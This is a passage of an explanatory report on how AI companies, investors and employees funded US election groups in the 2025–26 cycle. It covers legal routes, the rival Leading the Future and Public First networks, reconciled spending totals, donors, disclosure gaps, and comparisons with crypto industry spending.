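# Forecasting AI industry political spending and what it buys in elections

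## How AI companies and investors pay for elections, and what they want

AI companies, their investors and their employees became large spenders in American elections during the 2025–26 election cycle, which ended with the November 2026 midterms. Some want Congress to keep AI regulation light and set one national standard. Others, including Anthropic, a leading developer, want binding safety rules. Because of campaign finance law, most of the money goes to groups that buy advertising for and against candidates, not to the candidates themselves.

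### The legal routes

Federal law caps donations to candidates, which campaign professionals call hard money. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the rules, lists the caps in its *Contribution limits for 2025–2026*. An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election. The primary and the general election count separately, so one person can give at most $7,000 in an ordinary race. A corporation may not give candidates money from its own funds, but it may set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations from the company's shareholders, executives and their families and passes them on to candidates in small amounts.

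Two court rulings in 2010 allowed much more money into elections. In January, the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations and unions may spend unlimited amounts of their own funds on independent expenditures, which are messages that support or oppose a named candidate and are not coordinated with any campaign. In March, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government may not cap contributions to groups that make only independent expenditures. These groups soon became known as super PACs.

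Both courts upheld the duty to report, according to the FEC's summary of the first case and its 2010 account of the second, and neither touched the ban on corporate gifts to candidates. The routes open to an AI company or investor now look like this:

| Route | Limits | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Personal gift to a candidate | $3,500 per election | Donor's name, employer and amount, above a small threshold |
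| Corporate PAC | $5,000 a year from each donor; usually $5,000 per election to each candidate | Receipts and spending, in regular reports |
| Super PAC | No cap on gifts received or on independent expenditures; no gifts to candidates | Donors and spending |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | No cap on gifts received; election work may not be its primary activity | Candidate ads and political spending, but usually not donors |
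| State committee | Set by each state | Reports to the state regulator |
| Lobbying | None | Clients, issues and sums, in quarterly reports |

A super PAC is exempt from contribution caps only if it acts independently of candidates. *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) traces the reasoning to *Buckley v. Valeo*, in which the Supreme Court reasoned that an ad made without the candidate's involvement was worth less to the candidate and less likely to be part of a corrupt bargain. The law treats an ad made in cooperation with a campaign as a contribution, so the caps apply. In practice, the separation is weak. *The Impact of Organizational Characteristics on Super PAC Spending in Congressional Elections*, by Goodliffe and Herrnson, describes "redboxing", in which a party or candidate posts on a public web page the messages, target voters,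 timing and video footage that it would like outside groups to use. Super PACs also may not take money from foreign nationals or federal contractors, which matters for AI companies that sell to the government.

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit offers donors privacy but must exist mainly to promote social welfare. It may lobby without limit, as the law firm Skadden explains in *The Swiss Army Knife of Political Entities* (2025). It may also do some election work, though the limit is unsettled. In *The State of Play for 501(c)(4)s*, the law firm Steptoe reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has pointed to a ceiling of 50 percent of a group's activities, while others suggest 30 or 40 percent. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants a tighter limit, has filed a brief on the question in the lawsuit *Freedom Path v. IRS*.

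Nonprofits must report information about the large gifts they receive to the IRS, but the public generally never learns who gave them. When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit as the donor and usually doesn't show who funded the nonprofit. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026) documents that the super PACs closest to both parties' leaders in Congress routinely take money this way.

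Spending on candidates is easier to follow. The FEC requires committees to report independent expenditures within 48 hours once they reach $10,000, and in the last weeks before an election the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Nonprofits and other groups that are not registered committees face similar deadlines. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, updates its *AI Policy FEC Tracker* from these filings every six hours and identifies gifts from AI staff by the employer each donor lists. A tracker like this covers ads, transfers between PACs and personal gifts, but not state committees, lobbying, or "issue" ads that promote a bill without naming a candidate.

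Even reported spending can be opaque. Birnbaum (2026), writing for Bloomberg, described a Campaign Legal Center complaint accusing two AI-funded super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, of routing more than 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence, which would hide who received the money. The FEC could not have ruled on the complaint because it needs four members to approve enforcement and has had too few for over a year and a half, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. On December 1, 2026, a Senate committee sent two nominees to the full chamber, and their confirmation would restore the quorum. The law remains in force, but civil enforcement is on hold until then.

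In June 2026, during the election cycle, the Supreme Court struck down the caps on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates, which had been $65,300 for most House nominees (*NRSC v. FEC*). Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (*NRSC v. FEC*, 2026) note that super PACs and nonprofits still may not coordinate with candidates and that national parties still may not take corporate money. The ruling therefore makes giving to a national party, at up to $44,300 a year for its general account, somewhat more attractive to individual AI donors for 2028, but AI companies still can't give this way. Hong and colleagues expect super PACs to remain popular because no cap applies to them.

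### The groups and what they want

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, divides these groups more than any other issue. It varies in strength. A moratorium bars states from regulating, and Congress doesn't have to replace their laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium in 2025, but the Senate removed it from the bill. A ceiling sets federal rules that states may not go beyond, while a floor sets a federal minimum that states may exceed.

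The Great American AI Act, a 2026 bill, combines federal safety rules with partial limits on state AI laws. ArcaMax carried a report that the bill would override state requirements for summaries of training data and "federalize" California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most advanced models. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the bill the first serious attempt at a federal framework for such models, but argued that Congress should not pass it as drafted, partly because the preemption clause was too broad.

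The light-regulation groups want few rules and one federal standard. The largest is the Leading the Future network, which launched in August 2025. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman; Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir; the investor Ron Conway; and the AI search company Perplexity. Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. It also funds a state committee, American Mission Florida, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A separate offshoot, Build American AI, runs issue ads. The network is modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, also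 works for Fairshake.

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported the 2025 moratorium, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Leading the Future's stated position is milder. Vlasto told CNBC in *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) that the group seeks a "broad, national, consistent framework" and does not oppose state laws as such, citing the group's support for New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, rejects this position and urged Democrats in Congress to disavow the network's endorsement, arguing that preemption would wipe out state protections for children and workers.

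Meta set up its own political groups to influence state elections. *Lawmakers Face Mounting Tech Opposition Over AI Rules*, by Future Caucus, describes the first, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, which exists to elect state candidates of either party who support the American technology industry. A national super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, followed within weeks. This strategy does not depend on Congress overriding state AI laws. If Congress never does, friendly state legislators become more valuable to Meta because they will keep writing the rules.

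Groups that favour stronger safeguards want binding rules on AI, and their money comes largely from AI companies, AI staff or their allies. The largest is the Public First network, founded by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Its central organisation is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action. The network also has three PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

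Anthropic is the best-known donor to Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not name its donors. The public knows about the gift because Anthropic announced it. A spokesman told CNBC that the money may be used only for public education on AI policy, not for political purposes. But a gift that covers a nonprofit's education budget can still free other money for elections. The PACs do name their donors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to Public First PAC, as did employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). OpenAI's president and some of its employees are therefore funding opposite sides.

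The Public First network has fought attempts to override state laws, but it does not oppose federal preemption in principle. Carson told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". The network's dispute with Leading the Future is therefore about how much federal protection should come before preemption and what states may add afterwards. Both networks accept some guardrails, and their positions overlap on protecting children online.

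Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together entered later and are more hostile to the industry. Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 with money from technology workers, unions and parents (The Next Web, *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest*, 2026). Its backers include two teachers' unions, the AFT and the AAUP. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists Democratic donors, tech workers and teachers' unions as the two groups' funders.

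Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, warns that the usual label "pro-safety" covers groups with different aims. Public First's donors worry that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they want both parties to take up the issue. The newer groups object to who controls AI, and they want to make the industry's political money a liability for any candidate who benefits from it. The clearest evidence of the newer groups' position on preemption is that the AFT, a backer, signed a union letter asking that federal AI law be "a floor, not a ceiling". The Economic Policy Institute published the letter.

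This is unusual for business money. Goodliffe and Herrnson found that between 2010 and 2016 businesses spent about $20 billion on federal lobbying, while super PACs registered by businesses made only $33 million in independent expenditures. Most companies want access to whoever holds office, so they give to incumbents of both parties and avoid attack ads, which can anger officeholders, shareholders and customers. The AI groups also back candidates of both parties, but they have been willing to run attack ads, which is typical of groups that want to change who holds office.

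### Votes, seats and laws

Saying that AI money "works" can mean that it moves votes, changes who holds a seat, or changes the law. Evidence for one of these claims can be nearly useless for judging another.

The effect of spending on votes should be measured as the persuasion effect, which is the change in a candidate's vote share or support, in percentage points, that an ad or other contact causes. The best tool is a randomised experiment. Researchers decide by chance who receives the ad, so voters who get it and voters who don't are otherwise alike on average, and any difference in how they vote beyond what chance would produce is caused by the ad. Win–loss records cannot replace such experiments, because spenders choose their races. According to Goodliffe and Herrnson, the National Association of Realtors' super PAC spent its money between 2010 and 2016 on positive ads, almost all for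 sitting members of Congress. Incumbents usually win, so a group with that strategy would have an excellent record even if its ads persuaded nobody. The error that arises when spenders pick races for reasons that also affect who wins is called the selection effect.

An ad campaign wins a seat only if it shifts the margin enough to change the winner. Suppose it raises a candidate's share of the two-party vote by half a point. The opponent loses the same half point, so the margin moves by one point. A candidate who would have lost by 0.8 points now wins by 0.2, but one who would have lost by six points still loses by five. More generally, a persuasion effect of *p* points can flip only races that the candidate would otherwise have lost by less than 2*p*. The number of seats that money buys therefore depends on how many races are that close, whether the spenders can find them in advance, and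 how much the other side spends in reply. Experiments on voters do not settle those questions. Researchers need statistical comparisons across many House races and close study of single contests, and they must separate the effect of the money from everything else that moved the result. In 2026 a national swing to the Democrats pushed in the same direction as some of the AI spending, and Gage cautions that the two are hard to tell apart.

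Changing a law usually takes more than winning a seat. A new member has one vote among 435 in the House or 100 in the Senate, and a bill also needs leaders who will schedule it and normally a president who will sign it. Money can also change a law without changing any seat. Lobbyists may get a better hearing, or a lawmaker may soften a bill for fear of attack ads at the next election. The relevant evidence is how lawmakers vote, what they put into bills, and whether they shift after groups spend money or threaten to. This evidence is hard to interpret because donors favour politicians who already agree with them. Goodliffe and Herrnson, summarising earlier research, write that interest groups know a contribution does little to change a politician's ideology but can influence what an incumbent does in other areas of policy.

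New York's RAISE Act shows why it is hard to measure what election spending buys. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, helped lead the bill. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, and the Leading the Future network then supported the final version. The network still spent against Bores when he ran for Congress, largely because of the stricter draft. The industry got a milder law before anyone voted in that race, so counting wins and losses would miss it. It is also unclear from the change alone whether election money, ordinary lobbying or Hochul's own judgement caused it.

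## What the campaign finance records show for AI in 2025–26

Super PACs focused on AI spent about $80 million for and against federal candidates in the 2026 cycle. A few donors supplied most of the disclosed money, and the best-funded network finished the cycle with more than $20 million unspent. These figures come from filings made before the post-election reports, which were due December 3, 2026, so the final balances may differ somewhat.

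### Spending for and against candidates

Of the two most widely circulated totals, the later one is, oddly, lower. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats as of November 3, using Tech Influence Watch, a tracker White runs. Gage took a total of $72.3 million from Transformer's tracker as of November 6, with $27.9 million from light-regulation groups and $44.4 million from stronger-safeguards groups.

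The trackers' totals differ partly because they cover different committees. The narrowest count, in PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, covers only the Leading the Future and Public First networks. By November 11, Think Big had spent $19.7 million and American Mission $16.3 million on the light-regulation side, while Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $18.9 million and Defending Our Values $7.9 million on the other, for a total of $62.8 million. The lead committees, Leading the Future and Public First PAC, spent nothing directly on candidates because they pass their money to these four.

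Transformer's list is longer. Transformer picks committees by hand from FEC filings, news reports and corporate disclosures, according to its *About This Tracker*. Gage names several groups outside the main networks that favour stronger safeguards, including Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together, You Can Push Back (a vehicle of Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen) and Dream NYC, whose donors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Public First's PACs account for only $26.8 million of the $44.4 million, so groups like these must have spent most of the other $17.6 million. On the light-regulation side, Gage adds Building the Future, a newer super PAC in the Leading the Future network that supports data centers, and Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative ally. White's tracker is similarly broad. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*,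 used it to total what American Mission and Building the Future spent on one Senate race.

Transformer's light-regulation figure appears to be so low because it leaves out the spending against Alex Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Different committee lists do not explain it. PaidForPolitics divides that side's $36.0 million into $27.9 million for candidates and $8.2 million against Bores, and the $27.9 million is the same as Transformer's figure for the whole side. On October 16, Transformer's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) put the network's spending at $28.4 million, including the $8.2 million against Bores, and a total for the whole side three weeks later should not be smaller.

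The most likely explanation is that the $27.9 million leaves out the money spent against Bores. Adding it back gives a total of $80.5 million, which is close to White's. The match could be partly luck, since Transformer also tracks groups that PaidForPolitics omits, and amended filings sometimes lower a total. Including the Bores money reduces the stronger-safeguards groups' spending lead over their opponents from about $16 million in the published split to about $8 million.

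| Count | Date | Light-regulation | Stronger-safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaidForPolitics, two main networks only | November 11 | $36.0M | $26.8M | $62.8M |
| Gage, from Transformer's tracker | November 6 | $27.9M | $44.4M | $72.3M |
| The same, plus $8.2M against Bores | November 6 | $36.1M | $44.4M | $80.5M |
| White, from Tech Influence Watch | November 3 | Not split this way | Not split this way | $79M |

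White counts $50.2 million spent to help Democrats and $28.8 million spent to help Republicans. These totals don't show how much each of the two AI camps spent, because both main networks fund candidates of both parties. White's Democratic total also includes $14.5 million spent against Democrats' opponents, which seems to include the ads against Bores that helped another Democrat.

The New York primary distorts other counts too. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reported on October 30 that pro-AI groups had spent over $29 million and AI sceptics $21 million. It named only two candidates with more than $1 million in support from the sceptics. Bores was not one of them, although Public First's side had spent about $15 million on his behalf. Taken at face value, the totals would mean that the industry's critics had been outspent.

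Much of the money was spent early. As of April 10, 2026, Transformer's tracker showed $11.71 million in spending, with $8.15 million from light-regulation groups and $3.56 million from the other side. By the end of the cycle, the other side had spent more. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from FEC records that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, about four-fifths of their total for the cycle. As of October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races (Sataua, citing the same analysis), mostly in safe seats.

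Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that groups and individual donors on the safety side had together spent $48 million by mid-October. That total is not comparable with any of the figures above because it combines personal gifts with super PAC ads. It also includes Guardrails Alliance, for which the article cites $11.7 million raised by the group's super PAC and nonprofit combined.

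### Where Leading the Future's money went

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a $100 million network, but its FEC filings add up to less. The network had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025 and still held $49.6 million of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Its lead committee raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, bringing the total to $75.8 million. Citation Needed's *Networks*, a page of White's tracker, gives the same total for the network's three main committees at mid-year.

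After that, donations nearly stopped. In the second quarter the lead committee transferred $20 million to Think Big and American Mission, and its balance fell from about $51 million to $31.5 million, so it can't have raised much more than its running costs. Hashim and Irwin noted that it reported no donations in the third quarter.

In April 2026, however, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios), at least $64 million more than the committees had disclosed. Some of the difference may be pledges that were never paid. According to Curi, Greg Brockman planned to give a second $25 million but withdrew the offer, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI staff. With that gift, Brockman and his wife would have matched the $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz's founders, and the two pairs of donors would together have given the $100 million announced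 at launch. If the $140 million included the second gift, about $39 million is still unexplained. That money may be in the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, but nobody outside the network can confirm this because the nonprofit reports neither its donors nor most of its spending to the FEC.

The disclosed $75.8 million is easier to trace. The network had spent $28.4 million on candidates by mid-October and $36.0 million by November 11. Reports differ on how much remained in October. Hashim and Irwin wrote that the committees held over $20 million, while Sataua, citing The Intercept, gave $34 million across the network. The higher figure fits better with Gage's report after the election that the network had more than $20 million left, since spending another $7.6 million from $34 million would have left about $26 million.

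By those numbers, the network spent between $14 million and $20 million of its disclosed money on something other than ads for and against federal candidates. The one known item is $3 million that Leading the Future gave to American Mission Florida, a state committee that the Tech Oversight Project expected to spend money on the governor's race. The rest presumably went to staff, consultants, polling and similar costs.

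PaidForPolitics reports that light-regulation groups gave $47.0 million to other political committees. This is mostly the same money as the $36.0 million in spending, recorded at an earlier stage. In the first half of 2026 alone, Leading the Future sent $15 million each to Think Big and American Mission, which then used the money to buy ads. Adding up the receipts of every committee in the network would count those dollars twice.

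The payments to Delaware companies do not explain the gap either. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Think Big and American Mission paid these corporations as vendors for their campaign work, so the $36.0 million already includes most of that money. The total was up from just over $10 million for the year in May, when the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that the two companies had registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their official addresses.

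The public can't see which firms made the ads, bought the airtime and sent the texts, or what they charged. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* argues that neither company appears to be a genuine commercial vendor dealing at arm's length with its super PAC. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* guesses at two possible motives. Vendors may have wanted to avoid attention for opposing AI regulation, or they may have worried about working for a bipartisan client when politicians expect them to serve one party.

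### Who gave the money

Three gifts made up $75 million of the $75.8 million that Leading the Future disclosed, or 99 percent. Sataua reported from FEC filings that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million together. The network's other well-known backers, including Ron Conway, Joe Lonsdale and Perplexity, contributed about one percent of the total between them.

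Analysts differ on whether to count the Andreessen Horowitz money as corporate or individual. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that tracks corporate political spending, attributed $50.1 million of Leading the Future's money to corporations. This must be largely the same $50 million that other counts credit to Andreessen and Horowitz personally, because the total is too small to include another $50 million on top of the Brockmans' gift. The two men appear to have given through their venture capital firm. Comparisons of corporate and individual AI money therefore depend on how a source classifies these gifts, which make up about two-thirds of the network's funds.

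The Public First network is harder to describe because it raises most of its money through a nonprofit. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026. Axios reported at the end of June that the company had given nothing more, but Anthropic's total had reached $40 million by November, according to Gage. Sledge noted that Anthropic's terms bar the nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

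Public First Action did fund election work, giving nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter (Axios). At that time it claimed to have raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, so it could have made the transfer without using Anthropic's restricted gift. Whether it did so can't be verified from FEC filings. The sources of the other $60 million are also largely unknown.

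Contributions from named donors total much less. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, including $1 million from Dario Amodei and more than $2 million in total from employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Defending Our Values reported gifts of $1,000 to $100,000 from a few employees of Anthropic and the software company Adobe. The donor base is wider than Leading the Future's, but most of these donors work at a few AI companies.

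Comparisons of cash on hand are misleading because the two networks keep their reserves in different places. Leading the Future holds its reserve in a super PAC, where the public can see the balance. Public First's three PACs ended June with about $2.1 million combined, but the nonprofit behind them had claimed more than $50 million on hand a few months earlier. Axios concluded in July that safety groups were far behind the industry in fundraising. Mid-year FEC receipts support that conclusion, with the industry network ahead by about eight to one ($75.8 million to $9.2 million), but its lead was less than two to one by the networks' own claims ($140 million to $80 million).

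A mid-year version of Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* lists more than $207 million in contributions from people and companies with AI interests to 851 federal recipients. Of this, $75.1 million went to Leading the Future, $42 million to Donald Trump (which the tracker counts as his campaign and committees supporting him), and $23.8 million to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC. The total is much larger than the $80 million and covers all giving by these donors. It measures the political weight of AI's wealthy backers, but it is a poor measure of spending to influence AI policy because many of them also care about taxes, cryptocurrency or the party in power.

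### Gifts to candidates and company PACs

Hard money from AI company staff is small compared with super PAC spending. A reader commenting on a Transformer article about such gifts put hard money at $880,000 and super PAC spending on AI-related races at $25 million, a ratio of about one to 28. The date and scope of that comparison are imprecise, but the order of magnitude is plausible given the legal caps. Matching the Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future would take more than 3,500 gifts of $7,000, the usual maximum from one donor to one candidate.

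Some of this giving is a direct response to the super PACs. Curi names donors such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood, an AI safety research group. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and has supported both Democrats and Republicans, told Curi he began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising because he did not want candidates to keep quiet for fear of a wealthy opponent. Donors with this motive are likely to give more when the industry's spending rises, which complicates forecasts that treat the two sides' budgets as independent.

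Company executives appear to give for other reasons. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists direct gifts from AI companies and executives in races where AI super PACs did not spend. Twenty candidates on that list received about $2.0 million, and 15 of them were incumbents seeking re-election. Republican Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska received the most, $231,300. The list also includes House leaders from both parties: Speaker Mike Johnson ($108,887), Hakeem Jeffries ($104,300) and Katherine Clark ($96,000). This resembles the ordinary business practice of giving to whoever holds office, unlike the attack on Bores.

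Corporate PACs do the same on a similar scale. PaidForPolitics counts $893,000 in campaign gifts from Google's PAC, $859,000 from Amazon's and $587,000 from Microsoft's. These companies have many interests in Washington besides AI, so it is unclear how much of this money was meant to influence AI policy. Anthropic created its own PAC, AnthroPAC, in April 2026, and it had given only $62,000 to campaigns by November. OpenAI has no corporate PAC.

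### State races, ballot measures and lobbying

Meta has committed the most to state politics. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) gives both $45 million and $65 million for Meta's state-level groups. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for Meta's California committee, which together make $65 million.

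The same tracker described both of these committees as dormant and put Meta's actual spending at $1.9 million, through Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. The page is undated, but its figure of $26.3 million for Leading the Future's spending places it between midsummer and mid-October. Most of the $1.9 million was spent early. The Texas Tribune reported that a Meta-backed PAC put more than $1.2 million into Texas's state primaries, including races for comptroller and the legislature. Meta owns data center campuses in Texas, where officials had been arguing over whether to regulate data centers. If the rest of the $65 million remained unspent in November, Meta has a larger reserve for state races than Leading the Future has for federal ones.

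Besides Meta, groups on both sides of the regulation debate were trying to influence state contests, Chenoweth (2026) reported in August in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. No tracker adds up their spending nationally. White leaves state races out of Tech Influence Watch because each state runs its own disclosure system, and reconciling 50 of them is too much work for one person. The Tech Oversight Project's *Election 2026* (2026) attempts a broader count, drawing on Internal Revenue Service and other public records as well as FEC filings. By June 12 it listed 17 PACs that had together raised more than $237 million and spent more than $54 million. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against these groups, and its totals are too broad to compare with those in the table above, but the ratio of spending to fundraising is similar, at less than a quarter.

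Ballot measures also fall outside the federal system. Gage counts 41 local measures on data centers across 10 states in November 2026, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Campaigns for and against these measures report to state or local officials, if they have to report at all, and none of the totals above includes them. The omission matters because data centers were among the most contested AI issues of the year and developers had an obvious financial interest in the outcome.

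Federal lobbying is also separate, since companies report it quarterly to Congress rather than to the FEC. Each report gives one sum for all the issues the company lobbied on, so a total for Google or Meta combines AI with privacy, antitrust, tax and other issues, and the AI share can't be reliably separated out. The reported sum is a much better guide to AI lobbying for a company that sells little besides AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Goodliffe and Herrnson's finding that business lobbying far exceeds business super PAC spending suggests that the $80 million understates what the industry pays to influence policy, though the difference may be smaller than in other industries because AI groups put unusual emphasis on elections.

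### What federal filings leave out

Nonprofit donors are the largest gap in the records. Two nonprofits, Build American AI and Public First Action, may together have handled more money than all the AI super PACs. Innovation Council Action, also a 501(c)(4), has the backing of White House adviser David Sacks. It planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to help or oppose, according to Axios.

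Much of what these nonprofits buy, including issue ads, does not appear in the records either. An ad that names a candidate without telling viewers how to vote may count as an "electioneering communication", but only if it runs on television or radio, is aimed at the candidate's own voters, and airs within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. The same ad does not appear in the data if it airs before that window. Even when an ad qualifies, the nonprofit must disclose only those donors who gave specifically to pay for the ads, as Citation Needed's *About* explains.

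Committees report large independent expenditures within a day or two but report donations monthly or quarterly, so their reported spending can exceed their reported receipts. At mid-year, White's tracker credited Public First's three PACs with $9.2 million raised and $20.8 million spent, which is impossible unless the receipts were out of date. Building the Future reported no donations through September 30 and then spent $400,000 on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Its donors must have given after the reporting period ended, so voters could not learn who they were from that report.

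Estimates for a single race can therefore differ widely. AI groups' spending in support of Graham is $2.3 million according to PaidForPolitics, $3.2 million according to Transformer's tracker, $4.5 million according to Rouhandeh and $4.8 million according to Sataua. PaidForPolitics counts only American Mission, while Sataua also counts Building the Future. Elsewhere the differences are smaller. For the Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz, Sataua's analysis of the filings found $259,574 in support, while CNBC reported $310,000. National totals vary less between sources, but an analyst relating spending to votes in one district should use the individual filings.

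Deciding whose money counts as AI money also takes judgement. Transformer matches donors by listed employer, which misses investors, spouses and anyone who describes their employer vaguely. White includes executives, senior employees and major investors whose gifts seem connected to their role in the industry, and acknowledges making judgement calls. Andreessen Horowitz is a hard case because it has large stakes in both AI and cryptocurrency and funds super PACs for each.

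## What crypto, drug and finance companies have spent

One election cycle of AI spending is a weak basis for a forecast because it doesn't show whether spending will rise or fall from $80 million. The cryptocurrency, drug and finance industries have longer records. Crypto is the closest parallel, since Leading the Future copied its two-party super PAC network and some of the same donors funded both. Drug and finance companies have spent money on politics for decades, mostly through channels other than super PACs.

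### Crypto

Crypto's first surge of political money came from one company, the exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, reported $39.9 million in contributions in 2021 and 2022, according to Roll Call's *FTX leaders' political donations topped $1M weeks before bankruptcy* (2023). Ryan Salame, who co-led an FTX subsidiary, gave $23.7 million, nearly all of it to Republicans. Bankman-Fried, Salame and the engineering chief, Nishad Singh, gave $71 million in total (Blockworks' *List of Democrats, Republicans Staying Silent On FTX Donations Grows*). FTX executives and staff had helped more than 40 percent of the members of the next Congress, either directly or through super PACs.

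Little of this money went toward crypto policy. InfluenceWatch, a conservative research site, lists $27 million from Bankman-Fried to Protect Our Future PAC, which mostly backed Democrats in House races, and only $2 million to GMI PAC, which focused on crypto. Prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried had used company funds to make donations in other executives' names, as Fortune (2023) reported, though they later dropped the campaign finance charge. FTX went bankrupt three days after the 2022 election, and its new management tried to recover the donations.

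The 2022 total is therefore a poor baseline for measuring growth. Fairshake and its two affiliates spent $133.0 million on independent expenditures in the 2024 cycle, 1.9 times what the FTX executives gave but more than 60 times Bankman-Fried's gift to GMI PAC. Neither ratio is much help in estimating how fast an established industry group's spending grows.

The 2024 cycle is the better starting point. FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025) gives Fairshake's receipts as $260.1 million. The network spent about half of that on ads for and against candidates and still had about a quarter, $67.4 million, in its three accounts at the end of 2024. Leading the Future also spent about half of its disclosed money on candidates in its first cycle, so for both groups the amount raised was a poor guide to the amount spent.

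Fairshake's network raised $147.1 million and spent $154.5 million in the 2026 cycle, its second, according to Citation Needed's *FairShake*. Spending rose 16 percent from the previous cycle while fundraising fell 43 percent, and the network covered the shortfall with its reserve from 2024. The real fall in fundraising was probably larger, because the 2026 total appears to include a $23 million gift that Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, made on December 20, 2024, a date the FEC assigns to the previous cycle.

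The same problem affects estimates of what Fairshake has left for 2028. Citation Needed lists $67.4 million in remaining cash, the same as the network's balance at the end of 2024. Adding the 2026 receipts to that balance and subtracting ad spending leaves about $60 million, or about $37 million if the Coinbase gift has been counted twice. Overhead would reduce either figure.

Coinbase, the payments company Ripple, and the partners of Andreessen Horowitz gave $136.8 million, or 93 percent of the 2026 total. Their budgets were fairly stable. Ripple, for example, had given $49 million to crypto-aligned groups by August 2024, according to Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024), and it gave Fairshake's network $48.5 million in the 2026 cycle.

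Andreessen and Horowitz moved money from crypto to AI. *Money in Politics Roundup* (Massoglia, 2025) reports that they gave $70 million to crypto super PACs in the 2024 cycle. In the 2026 cycle they gave about $24 million to Fairshake's crypto network and $50 million to Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, for a total of about $74 million. Two-thirds of Leading the Future's disclosed money may therefore have been redirected from crypto. A forecast that projects crypto and AI spending separately, each with its own growth rate, would overstate what these two men are likely to give.

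*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the crypto industry's midterm spending at $170 million, which implies that groups other than Fairshake spent about $15 million. Crypto corporations also gave $56.2 million to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC, including $35 million from Crypto.com, according to *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026). Claypool works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes this kind of spending.

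Like Leading the Future, the crypto group Fellowship PAC had unfulfilled pledges. It promised to spend at least $100 million but had reported only $11 million in receipts when Claypool wrote in June 2026, and $10 million of that came from the Wall Street firm Cantor Fitzgerald.

### Drug companies

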